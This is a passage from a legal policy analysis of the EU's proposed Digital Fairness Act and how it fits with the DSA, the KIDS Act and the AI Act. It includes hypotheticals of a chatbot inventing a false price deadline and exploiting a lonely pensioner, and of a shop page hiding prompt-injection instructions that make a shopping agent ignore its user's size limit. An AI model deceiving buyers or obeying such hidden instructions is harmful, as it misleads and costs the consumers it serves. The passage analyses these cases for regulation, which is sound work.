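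The UCPD currently applies to both companies, since disproportionate obstacles to cancelling can make a practice aggressive. The DSA's dark-pattern ban does not apply to the shop, which is not a platform. On the broad reading of Article 25(2), it does not apply to the marketplace's membership either, although the marketplace is one of the largest platforms in Europe. The Belgian authority can act against the shop, and the network of national consumer authorities can negotiate with the marketplace. In 2022, after talks with the Commission and national authorities, Amazon agreed to let European customers cancel Prime in two clicks.

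The Commission could try using Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection. But proving that a marketplace had failed to do so would be a roundabout way of dealing with one cancellation page. The Commission's largest DSA fine on a marketplace did not concern design. Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine* that the €550 million penalty in July 2026 was for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products.

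Under the DFA, Article 10 would apply to both companies. The Commission could investigate the marketplace and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Belgium would remain responsible for enforcement against the shop, and could fine it up to the maximum that Belgian law sets for domestic cases.

The result changes again if the customer is a business. If the marketplace charges its sellers a monthly fee and makes them go through the same five screens to leave, the DSA protects them, but the UCPD and the DFA do not.

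| Who is trying to leave | Law today | Law under the DFA | Authority under the DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer with a marketplace membership | UCPD | DFA | Commission, or national consumer authorities |
| Consumer with a coffee subscription | UCPD | DFA | Belgian consumer authority |
| Seller on the marketplace | DSA Article 25 | DSA Article 25 | Commission, or the Digital Services Coordinator where the marketplace is established |
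| Office that buys coffee from the shop | National law | National law | Usually the Belgian courts |

### Children and the KIDS Act

Several of the DFA's rules depend on a customer's age, but the European Commission left age checks to a separate regulation, the EU KIDS Act, which it proposed on 17 September 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* spells out the name as "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy".

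The bill has more than 40 articles. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that it covers social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores and AI chatbots. Children under 13 could not open an account on a social network. Parents could set up a restricted account, limited to one hour a day, for a child of 13 or 14, and teenagers could open their own from 15. Providers would have six months to establish whether existing account holders were under 15, and would then have to deactivate any account whose holder's age they could not establish.

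The bill would also make parts of the Commission's DSA guidelines on minors binding. The guidelines, published in July 2025, explain the general duty in Article 28 of the DSA to keep minors safe, and recommend measures such as private accounts by default. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) gives Article 9 of the bill as an example. That article would bar social networks and video platforms from using designs likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. The authorities that enforce the DSA would also enforce these rules, with separate arrangements for chatbots and some games.

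These design duties would apply to every user unless the provider had established that the person was over 18. Social networks would therefore have to give adults who hadn't proved their age the children's version, without endless scrolling. This is stricter than the DFA, under which adults would have to switch such features off themselves. For social networks, the KIDS Act could achieve much of what critics of the DFA's off switch want, but only for adults who skip the age check.

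The KIDS Act and the DFA do not cover the same services. A game publisher would probably learn its players' ages through the KIDS Act's checks and could then apply the DFA's ban on selling loot boxes to minors. A fashion shop or a news site would have no such check, so the DFA's ban on profiling minors for advertising would apply there only if the company knew a user's age. Dreyer notes that messaging services also fall outside the KIDS Act. If a messaging app rewarded teenagers for daily streaks, their only protection would be the DFA's off switch.

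This division of labour depends on Parliament and Council adopting both bills at about the same time. The KIDS Act is at an early stage, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* invites comments on the proposal. If the DFA applied first, its rules for minors would start without the checks meant to support them. The European Commission has recommended that member states make age verification available to everyone by 31 December 2026, but the recommendation is not binding and does not oblige any shop to use the technology.

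### Missing protection or duplicated rules

The DSA Observatory argues that the DSA does little to address harmful design. Articles 34 and 35 are broad enough to cover it, but after three rounds of risk assessments the researchers found that platforms had mostly avoided examining their own recommendation systems and interfaces, and had written instead about "bad actors" who post illegal material. The researchers also object that the articles on systemic risks and dark patterns give consumers no concrete rights against a platform, and they want traders to have to prove that their designs do not exploit people.

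The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta of 3 December 2026 support the criticism of the risk assessments, although they concern scam advertisements rather than addictive design. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk from these advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. The objection about consumers' rights is overstated, because Article 54 of the DSA lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach, and the Amsterdam case shows that an organisation can obtain a court order.

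DIGITALEUROPE took the opposite view in October 2025, writing that existing laws, including the DSA, already address manipulative design, false urgency and addictive features "explicitly", and that a DFA would merely duplicate them. This is largely right about false urgency, which the UCPD very likely prohibits, but wrong about addictive features, which no operative provision of EU law mentions by name. A DFA also would not duplicate the DSA's platform rules for ordinary web shops, because those rules do not apply to them.

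Recent cases on addictive design give each side some support. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommendation system. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, notes that the fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. On sales of $186 billion, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on Instagram and Facebook, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. The Commission evidently considers the DSA strong enough to use against addictive design on the largest platforms.

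But the Commission decides whether there was a breach only after the company has had a chance to inspect the file and reply to the preliminary findings. It had opened the TikTok case two years before issuing these findings, which TikTok called "categorically false". In November 2026 the Commission also told TikTok to change its "For You" feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). That case concerns harmful content the feed may show to children and vulnerable users, which a consumer law on addictive features would not necessarily address.

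In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X. A successful challenge could narrow what "deceptive design" means under Article 25, and courts might then read the similar wording in the DFA the same way.

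The fear that the DFA would duplicate the DSA is most justified for addictive design on very large platforms. The DFA exempts platforms from its advertising ban where the DSA already applies, and the DSA exempts practices covered by consumer law from its dark-pattern ban. There is no similar exemption for platforms that must both offer an off switch under the DFA and reduce systemic risks under the DSA. TikTok could satisfy the DFA by adding a prominent switch to turn off endless scrolling, and the Commission could still find under the DSA that too few people used the switch for it to reduce the risk.

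If TikTok hid the switch, the Commission could open proceedings under both laws, each of which caps fines at 6% of turnover. The rule against double punishment would limit how the Commission could use the same facts in both cases, but companies would still have to prepare for two procedures. Parliament and the Council could prevent this by specifying which law the Commission should use first.

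## How the proposal fits with the AI Act, and what it says on AI shopping agents

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, applies alongside consumer law, unlike the DSA's dark-pattern ban, which gives way to it. Article 2(9) of the Act leaves EU consumer protection law unaffected, and a recital describes the bans on manipulative AI as complementary to the UCPD. A company that sells through a chatbot therefore has to comply with both the AI Act and consumer law.

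### Manipulation, vulnerability and disclosure in the AI Act

An authority that relies on Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has to show that an AI system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It must also show that the system materially distorted people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. These requirements resemble the UCPD's general clause. But Article 5(1)(a) also requires that the decision cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and the UCPD does not.

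Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The ban requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not deception. In its December 2025 position paper, BEUC cited this provision as evidence that newer EU laws no longer tie vulnerability to permanent characteristics. The DFA takes a similar approach by referring to serious misfortunes and circumstances.

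Article 50 deals with transparency. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". That is almost exactly how the UCPD describes the average consumer. Another paragraph would require a call centre to tell customers if it uses AI to detect anger in their voices.

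All of these rules now apply. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), an overview by the law firm William Fry, gives the original dates as 2 February 2025 for the chapter containing Article 5 and 2 August 2026 for most of the rest, including Article 50. The EU has since postponed parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules on high-risk systems. The only change to Article 50 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content.

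| Rule | What an authority must show | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive technique, distorted decision, significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act Article 5(1)(b) | Exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour, significant harm | The same |
| AI Act Article 50(1) | No notice that the customer is dealing with AI | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
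| UCPD Article 6 | False or deceptive information likely to change a transactional decision | Set by each state |
| DFA Article 10 | Interface likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort economic behaviour | 6% of worldwide turnover if the Commission acts |

### A chatbot that invents a deadline

A language-learning app sells a one-year subscription for €40. Its chatbot tells a hesitant visitor that the price will double in ten minutes. The price never changes, but she believes the chatbot and subscribes.

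The AI Act's ban on manipulation probably does not apply. The deadline was deceptive and changed her decision, but losing €40 is hardly significant harm. An authority could point out that Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to a "group of persons", and that 100,000 such losses would total €4 million. Whether many small losses add up to significant harm is unsettled. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 treat scale as one factor alongside others, such as severity and the vulnerability of the people affected.

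The case would be stronger if the chatbot had learned that a lonely pensioner agrees to almost anything after a long chat, and had sold him thirty subscriptions in a year, costing him €1,200. A recital expressly allows for harm that accumulates over time, and the authority could also rely on his age under Article 5(1)(b).

Under the UCPD, the single €40 sale is enough. The invented deadline falls under point 7 of the blacklist, like the sofa shop's timer. The company might reply that the language model made up the deadline without being told to. That could be a defence under point 7, which requires an aim to force an immediate decision, and perhaps under the AI Act, which requires "purposefully" deceptive techniques.

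If a company's chatbot invents a deadline, it would not help the company under Article 6 of the UCPD to show that the error was unintentional or affected only one consumer. In 2015 the Court of Justice decided a case about a Hungarian cable company whose employee had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The Court held that a wrong statement to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the company made it unintentionally. The chatbot's error is hard to distinguish from the employee's.

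Proving what the chatbot said could be harder than showing that it broke the law. A chatbot can give each visitor a different answer, and usually only the company has the full record. BEUC pointed out that the UCPD lets courts ease the burden of proof only for factual claims. A stated deadline is a factual claim, but flattering a customer or playing on her guilt may not be. BEUC wanted the company to have to prove compliance once a consumer presented indications of an unfair practice.

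The DFA would change the outcome for this chatbot very little, but it would make it easier to act against one that pressured visitors without saying anything false, because Article 10 covers manipulation as well as deception and does not require significant harm. This assumes that a chat window counts as an online interface, which seems likely. The notice required by the AI Act would not have helped the visitor much, since she could know she was talking to software and still believe the deadline.

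### Reaching a person instead of a chatbot

The proposal would also require traders to give consumers a way to reach a person, which Xinhua describes as ensuring "access to human customer service". This is one of the new obligations in Chapter III, so a company that offered only a chatbot would be committing an unfair practice. How much the requirement helps consumers will depend on details such as how long they have to wait.

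The CRD already provides a narrower right for financial services. Since June 2026, people who take out a loan or insurance online have had the right to ask for a human if the trader uses a chatbot or similar tool. The right applies before they sign the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

In its position paper, BEUC discussed the right to a human contact and contracts made by AI in separate sections under problems with contracts. Neither is among the paper's fourteen headline recommendations, which suggests that BEUC considered subscriptions and dark patterns more urgent.

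The DFA contains the rules on AI agents. The Simplification Directive affects these agents mainly by amending the CRD, whose information duties and right of withdrawal also protect people when an agent buys something for them.

### What Articles 26 and 27 would require

An AI shopping agent can search for a product, choose one and pay for it. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 report by Christoph Busch, cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. An earlier paper by Busch, summarised in Tamim's *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (2025), called for rules on such agents and warned that a DFA without them could be outdated from the start.

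*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by William Fry published by Legal 500, gives the fullest account of the proposed rules. Some of the proposal's content is in binding articles and some is only in recitals.

| Place in the proposal | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 | Definition | An "automated system" is software that can act and decide with legal effects for its user, including by concluding contracts, without needing human intervention |
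| Article 26 | Duty | Consumers choose how much the agent may do alone, and receive key information before confirming a contract |
| Article 26(4)(b) | Duty | The agent discloses payments and conflicts of interest and asks for confirmation |
| Article 27 | Relief for traders | Lighter information duties where both sides of a transaction are automated |
| Recitals | Explanation | AI systems under human oversight are included; using an agent does not waive consumer rights |

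Article 26 applies to traders that make such systems available to consumers. It covers a retailer's own shopping assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops, but not financial services. A chatbot that only answers questions about delivery would not meet the definition.

When consumers first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria they set, or let the agent buy without asking. In the Czech trade press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš gives a maximum price as an example of a criterion. He adds that the trader would have to confirm the choice on a durable medium, such as an e-mail the consumer can keep. Consumers could change their choice at any time.

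The definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Dolejš cites the law firm Bristows, which concludes that it may also cover simpler tools with fixed rules. A printer service that orders ink whenever the level falls below 10% could therefore need the same three settings as an advanced AI agent. This prevents disputes over whether a product is AI, but a very simple service might have to show its customers a menu they do not need.

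The AI Act applies to shopping agents that are AI systems, but it contains no specific rules on how they buy things. In the statements by Busch and colleagues, Busch names AI buying agents as one of the gaps the DFA would fill. Dolejš quotes him as calling Articles 26 and 27 the most innovative part of the proposal. Busch knows the subject well but is not a detached judge of these articles, because the Commission's impact assessment cites his work on agents.

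### Agents that earn commission

An AI shopping agent may recommend a shop because the shop pays for the recommendation. Under Article 26(4)(b), if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer had chosen full autonomy. According to Dolejš, the disclosure is meant to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

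Legal 500 compares this to the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes a client. It also points out that an agent funded by subscription fees could buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask the user each time such a contract came up. The rule would therefore favour agents that users pay for. People who chose a free agent would be interrupted more often, and many might start approving purchases without reading the notice.

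It is less clear how the rule would work for a retailer's own assistant. CERRE warns that merchants who run their own agents have an incentive to steer customers to their own products, and that customers may not notice. The recitals give a merchant's product preferences as an example of a conflict of interest. If every sale through a retailer's assistant involved such a conflict, customers would have to confirm each one and could never let the assistant reorder washing powder by itself, although the definition is clearly meant to cover such services. Parliament and Council could resolve this by limiting the rule to cases where the assistant chooses between products, so that repeating an earlier order would not require confirmation.

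### An agent that buys the wrong dishwasher

A woman with a small kitchen asks an independent agent to buy a dishwasher 45 cm wide for no more than €450. She has chosen full autonomy, and the agent's provider receives no commission. The agent orders a machine that is 60 cm wide.

There are two traders in this case, the shop that sold the dishwasher and the company behind the agent, which supplied a digital service. The agent is neither a trader nor a consumer, because it is not a person in law. If she had built the agent herself from free software, the shop might be the only trader, and Article 26 might not apply.

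For a dishwasher, existing law largely solves the problem. The CRD gives her 14 days after delivery to withdraw without giving a reason, and the proposal's recitals confirm that consumers keep such rights when they use an agent. She would get her money back but would probably have to pay for the return, perhaps €50.

If the agent had booked a hotel room for the wrong weekend, she would have no right of withdrawal, because the CRD excludes accommodation booked for specific dates. She would have to claim against the agent's provider. A 2019 directive on digital content and services gives consumers remedies, such as a price reduction, when a service does not work as promised, but it leaves compensation for further losses to national law. The new EU rules on product liability, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damage to property and lost data, but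 not the price of an unwanted hotel room.

CERRE concludes that existing law gives little guidance on how to divide such losses between the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader. Article 26 does not appear to fill this gap. It governs what the agent must ask and disclose before a purchase, so a provider could comply with it fully and still sell an agent that confuses 45 with 60.

It is also unclear whether the woman is bound by the contract. Under the CRD, a consumer who orders online must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, usually by clicking a button labelled with words to that effect. If the trader does not ensure this, the contract does not bind the consumer. CERRE considers it unresolved whether an agent can give this acknowledgement. If it cannot, she could back out of any purchase the agent made, and shops would have a good reason to block agents. If it can, the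 button loses much of its purpose, which is to warn people that they are about to commit to paying.

Article 26 supports the view that an agent can make contracts that bind the consumer, since letting consumers choose full autonomy would make little sense otherwise. But a court would have to infer this, and the CRD would still be worded for a human using a screen. The Simplification Directive would be an obvious place to settle the point, since it would amend the CRD anyway.

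### Whether an interface can deceive software

Whether the shop acted unfairly depends on why the agent bought the wrong machine. If the shop stated the width correctly and the agent misread it, the shop did nothing wrong.

If the shop's page gave the width as 45 cm, the information was false, and it should count as misleading even if no human read it. The shop might argue that it misled nobody, because the UCPD protects consumers' decisions and only the agent read the page. But the legal test is whether a practice is likely to mislead the average consumer, and a person reading the page would have believed the figure. The authority would not have to show that this customer had read it.

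A harder case is a page that shows people the right width but hides instructions for AI agents to ignore the size limit and order this model. Security researchers call this "prompt injection". The average consumer would never see the hidden text, so it could not mislead her directly. CERRE noted in July 2026 that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but does not give equivalent protection to the agents acting for them.

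The Commission's proposal does not clearly change this, because both parts of Article 10(1), as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, refer to "consumers". An authority would have the better argument under the second part, which covers distorting their economic behaviour, since the hidden text made the woman spend her money on something she had expressly ruled out. The shop would answer that under the UCPD, distorting consumers' behaviour means impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that she made no decision about this dishwasher.

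A court could reject that answer by treating the agent's decision as hers, since the agent acted on her instructions and she bears the consequences. Legal 500 compares this to a US case from August 2026, in which an appeals court lifted an injunction Amazon had obtained against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court regarded the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems. The case concerned a law against computer misuse, so it offers a European court an analogy at most.

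Treating the agent's decision as the consumer's could also weaken disclosure rules. An agent can read forty pages of terms in seconds, so a shop could argue that a charge mentioned on page 38 was not hidden, because the agent had read it. CERRE observes that disclosure rules were built around the limits of human attention, which do not apply to agents. If courts judged disclosure by what an agent can read, shops could put unwelcome information where only software would find it. The consumer would then depend on the agent to recognise what mattered to her.

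Parliament and Council could avoid much of this dispute by adding "or software acting on their behalf" to Article 10(1) and changing the definition of a transactional decision to match. They would still have to decide which practices the protection covers. Planting hidden instructions is clearly dishonest, but a shop that writes its product descriptions so that agents rank them higher is doing what shops have done with search engines for years.

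### CERRE's requests and the questions left open

The CERRE report called for three things, and the Commission met them to different degrees. The first was clarity on whether contracts made by agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them. The recitals help explain how consumer law applies, but the proposal only implies an answer on whether the contracts are valid.

CERRE also wanted companies to build information duties, consent and redress into the protocols that agents and shops use to communicate. A shop's system could then send the price, the seller's identity and the withdrawal terms in a standard form, and the agent could refuse any offer that lacked them. Article 27 sets different rules for transactions between two automated systems, but it eases information duties rather than building them into a protocol. If the shop sends less information and the agent's provider does not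 make up for it, the consumer may have less to rely on in a dispute.

The third request was for rules that distinguish between types of agent. Article 26 distinguishes agents by how much the consumer lets them do. It makes no general distinction between a marketplace's agent, an independent one and one built into a phone's operating system, although CERRE considers these separate problems. Only the rule on conflicts of interest is likely to affect them differently.

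CERRE acknowledges that early rules could misjudge a technology that is still developing, but considers waiting riskier because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had become dominant. This argument supports having rules on agents now, but does not show that a menu of three settings is the right rule. The Commission also could not add a missing rule on agents through its proposed powers to update the lists of deceptive designs and addictive features.

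On publication day, Sibony and colleagues left AI agents, personalised pricing and the question of whether the proposal is technologically neutral for later analysis. Agents and pricing may be closely connected. If the shop's system can detect that the woman's agent is allowed to spend up to €450, it can offer her a €400 dishwasher for €449. Article 13 would rarely prevent this, because it protects only known minors and vulnerable consumers.

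## The path through Parliament and Council

Parliament and Council, not the Commission, decide whether to adopt the three bills in the package. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, both must approve the same text, and either can propose changes, such as extending the free-trial rule to trials that cost €1. The Commission takes part in the negotiations and can withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted on it.

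### From committee to adoption

In Parliament, the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which also led the work on the DSA, handles consumer law. One member becomes the rapporteur, who drafts the committee's report and leads Parliament's negotiators, and each of the other political groups appoints its own negotiator. Members propose amendments and the committee votes on them. If the committee also votes to open talks with the Council, 72 of Parliament's 720 members can demand a plenary vote on that decision before the talks begin. The plenary always votes on the final text.

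In the Council, officials from the 27 governments review the text article by article in a working party on consumer protection. The country holding the six-month presidency chairs the meetings and drafts compromises. Ambassadors take up the issues officials cannot settle, and ministers can then agree on a common position, known as a general approach.

The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more states can block a text if together they have more than 35% of the population. Germany, Italy and Poland have about 40% between them, so with any fourth country they could stop the DFA. All three signed the October 2025 letter on simplification, though that does not commit them to opposing this law.

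Once both institutions have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in trilogues to agree on one text. Parliament and Council then vote on it, lawyers check it in all 24 official languages, and it appears in the EU's Official Journal. Most EU laws pass this way at first reading, which has no time limit. If Parliament and Council cannot agree, a second reading follows, with deadlines of three or four months for each side. Parliament then needs 361 votes, a majority of all its members, to amend or reject the Council's text. If they still cannot agree, the last resort is a conciliation committee.

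### Eight weeks for the national parliaments

National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposal breaches the principle of subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes. In countries with two chambers, such as Germany, each chamber has one.

National parliaments have 54 votes in total. If objections reach a third of these (18), the Commission must review the proposal but may keep it unchanged. If they reach a majority (28), the Commission must justify keeping it, and the European Parliament (by a majority of votes cast) or 55% of the Council's members can then end the procedure. By 2025, national parliaments had reached the lower threshold only three times, and the Commission had withdrawn only one of those proposals, a 2012 text on the right to strike.

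A fourth case seems unlikely here. National parliaments have had little freedom to set their own rules on unfair practices since 2007, so they would struggle to argue that the EU was taking over a national task. The German associations' complaint that a regulation is unnecessary is mainly about proportionality, which this check does not cover.

The eight weeks start when the national parliaments have the text in all official languages, so they end on 6 January 2027 at the earliest. Until then, except in urgent cases, Parliament's committee may not hold its final vote and the Council may not formally adopt a position.

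### The file in early December 2026

Neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described the proposal on 12 November. Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO) had discussed it on 9 November, two days before the Commission adopted it. Ströbele Romero reports that Kim van Sparrentak will negotiate for the Greens, but does not name a rapporteur.

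| Step | Who is responsible | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Commission (McGrath and Virkkunen) | Adopted on 11 November |
| Subsidiarity check | National parliaments | Open until at least 6 January 2027 |
| Parliament's position | IMCO, then the plenary | No final committee vote before the check ends |
| Council's position | Working party under the Irish presidency, then ambassadors and ministers | No formal position before the check ends |
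| Trilogues | Parliament's negotiators, the Council presidency and the Commission | Both institutions need a position first |
| Adoption | Parliament and Council | After the trilogues |

Ireland's Council presidency ends on 31 December, seven weeks after the Commission published the proposal, so later presidencies will do most of the work. Lithuania takes over for the first half of 2027 and Greece for the second, followed by Italy and Latvia in 2028 and Luxembourg in the first half of 2029. Parliament will also elect committee chairs in January 2027, halfway through its term.

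The next European election is due in June 2029, and Parliament will probably hold its last votes in April. If Parliament has completed its first reading by then, that vote stands. Unfinished committee work lapses unless the new Parliament decides to continue it, and a new Commission could withdraw the proposal. To finish comfortably, the negotiators have about 29 months from the proposal's publication.

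### Addictive design and games

Members of Parliament on the left have criticised the off switch in Article 17. Van Sparrentak told IMCO that the technology companies had wanted exactly this opt-out approach, and warned of a "historic mistake".

The Commission had considered having the features off by default for all users, as Katarina Barley and other critics want. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She expects companies to offer confusing settings, users to get annoyed, and someone eventually to propose weakening the rules in the name of simplification. She also asks whether a company accused of manipulating people through autoplay could defend itself by saying that users could have turned it off. Parliament and Council could prevent this by stating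 that Article 17 does not limit Article 10's ban on manipulative interfaces.

A stricter default would be harder to get through Parliament. The Social Democrats, the liberal Renew group, the Greens and the Left together won 312 seats in 2024. If every member voted and these groups were united, they would still need 49 more votes, most plausibly from the centre-right European People's Party. One possible compromise is to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default but leave streaks on, since Virkkunen's examples of features adults like were all streaks.

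The games industry wants Parliament and Council to move in the opposite direction. In a joint statement on 11 November, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation rejected the restrictions on loot boxes, virtual currencies, pay-to-win and features that keep people playing, and called for an "urgent reassessment". According to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), they said the DFA would leave players with fewer games and undermine existing safeguards such as age ratings, parental controls and spending tools.

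The heads of two large mobile games companies joined in the next day. In Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026), Todd Green, president of the Candy Crush maker King, warned of "dramatic consequences" for Europe's more than 1,000 mobile studios. The warning seems exaggerated if the rules for minors affect only games made for children, but much less so if the phrase "known to be used by" minors covers nearly every popular game. The industry's most realistic aim is therefore probably to narrow the definition of which games are covered.

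Domínguez de Olazábal objects to the same rules for a different reason. Ströbele Romero quotes her as saying that practices that harm everyone should be illegal for everyone, with extra protection for children only where they need it. If rules apply only to minors, more services also have to check users' ages, which Domínguez de Olazábal's organisation, EDRi, opposes. Extending the bans to adults would reduce the need for age checks but cost the games industry far more.

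There is also pressure to widen the test of vulnerability in Article 5(3). Jeannette Baljeu of Renew expressed doubts similar to Christel Schaldemose's. A broader test would also widen the rule on personalised pricing, so companies that set prices by profile would have a reason to oppose the change.

### Prices, advertising and small firms

Retailers complain that public discussion has focused on games, influencers and social media, although much of the burden would fall on retailers. On 12 November EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe objected to a "highly restrictive approach" to price comparisons, which they say would undermine legitimate business models. They also regret that the Commission left the 30-day rule on advertised discounts unchanged. That rule is in the Price Indication Directive, which the package does not amend, so Parliament and Council would have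 to add any change to it themselves.

Ticket sellers would have a new duty for cultural and sports events with dynamic pricing, where prices change with demand. They would have to show people in a virtual queue the current price and the highest possible price, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). For example, a fan expecting to pay €90 would learn while still in the queue that a ticket might cost €400. The duty would not cap the price, which should make it easier for the industry to accept.

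On 11 November, SMEunited, the European association of crafts and small businesses, asked Parliament and Council to remove overlaps with existing law and concentrate new obligations on the platforms and business models that pose the risks. Its president, Davide Galli, said a craftsperson with a web shop could not be expected to navigate several overlapping regimes. A general exemption for small firms would weaken the proposal considerably, because a small shop can use a fake countdown timer as easily as a large one. Exempting small firms only from selected duties, such as providing an off switch, would weaken it less.

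Advertisers have a strong interest in keeping Article 12 as it is. Members who want to restore the broader ban on exploiting vulnerabilities can cite the impact assessment's preferred option.

Influencer labels look less contentious. In conclusions from May 2024, cited on Parliament's page on the file, the Council invited the Commission and member states to encourage influencers to behave responsibly towards their audiences. On most other topics, the governments' known joint positions predate the proposal; they support closing gaps but also want less bureaucracy.

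BEUC supports the proposal, although it had asked for a stricter law in several respects, including a complete ban on paid loot boxes. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), published the day before the proposal, BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, urged Parliament and Council to "stand firm". This suggests that BEUC is more worried about losing what the Commission has offered than about failing to get more.

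### Legal form, enforcement and delegated acts

The German associations that opposed a regulation in the spring will probably press their government to ask for a directive. That would be hard to get if the Commission resisted. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council must be unanimous to amend a proposal against the Commission's will, except in conciliation. The Commission could also withdraw the proposal if amendments would defeat its purpose, as the Court of Justice ruled in a 2015 case about loans to countries outside the EU. But it would then lose its new consumer rules, so a blocking minority that insisted on a directive could still force it to negotiate.

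Central enforcement has broader support than the legal form it depends on. BEUC welcomes the Commission's proposed powers, and the three retail associations accept a stronger role for it within limits. SMEunited favours a bigger role for the Commission "in coordinating actions and sharing best practices", a list that does not include fines. It also wants the reform to take account of existing case law and private enforcement. Taking account of private enforcement would matter in Germany, where competitors and associations bring most cases. Governments may also hesitate to give the Commission cases that their own authorities now handle.

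The dispute over delegated acts is partly about who should decide on new bans. Sibony and colleagues want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, while the business associations whose letter DIGITALEUROPE (2026) published in March opposed any additions to it. Parliament and Council also have a reason to limit the power, since they would no longer vote on practices the Commission can ban by itself. They could, for example, let the power expire after five years unless renewed.

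The 12-month deadline in Article 40 will probably be the easiest point for the Commission to concede, because a longer period would delay the rules without weakening them. The EU has already had to postpone parts of the AI Act when companies and authorities were not ready. But doubling the period would expose consumers to another year of the harm the law is supposed to prevent.

### How the three bills depend on each other

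To fine traders itself, the Commission needs both the DFA and the new CPC Regulation, and it needs the DFA to remain a regulation.

| Outcome | Rules for traders | What the Commission could fine in the largest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopted as proposed | DFA | Breaches of the DFA, up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| DFA turned into a directive, CPC revision adopted | National laws | Nothing under the DFA; possibly breaches of regulations such as those on passenger rights |
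| UCPD kept, new digital rules in a regulation, CPC revision adopted | National laws and the new regulation | Breaches of the new digital rules only |
| DFA adopted, CPC revision stalls | DFA | Nothing |
| DFA stalls, CPC revision adopted | National laws based on the UCPD | Nothing on unfair practices in general; possibly breaches of other regulations |

If the CPC revision stalled, Article 30(4) of the DFA would refer to powers in a law that did not exist. The Commission would remain limited to coordinating national authorities, as Xinhua notes it is now. Those authorities could enforce the DFA under the current CPC Regulation, because the DFA would replace that regulation's reference to the UCPD with a reference to itself. Traders would still face the new rules and national fines, but the 6% ceiling would have no effect.

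Parliament and Council could avoid this by writing the Commission's powers into the DFA itself, as they did in the DSA. That would make the DFA longer and more contentious, and the Commission would get no new powers over other consumer laws. Parliament and Council could also delay Article 30(4) until the CPC revision was ready.

If the DFA became a directive, national authorities would still benefit from the CPC revision's deadlines and better coordination of penalties. Domínguez de Olazábal confirms that the new blacklist contains ten deceptive designs. Under a directive, the list would have to be transposed into 27 national laws, as would each later addition by delegated act.

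The Simplification Directive depends on the other two more politically than legally. According to EUbusiness, it would simplify the information traders must give before repeat purchases in an app and clarify how consumers can cancel digital media subscriptions within the withdrawal period. The DFA would work without these changes, but traders would have the new duties without the promised relief. Online lenders would also have to follow both the CRD's special rule on interfaces and the DFA's general one. Galli already calls the package's simplification measures "quite insignificant", so governments that care about simplification have reason to insist that the bills advance together.

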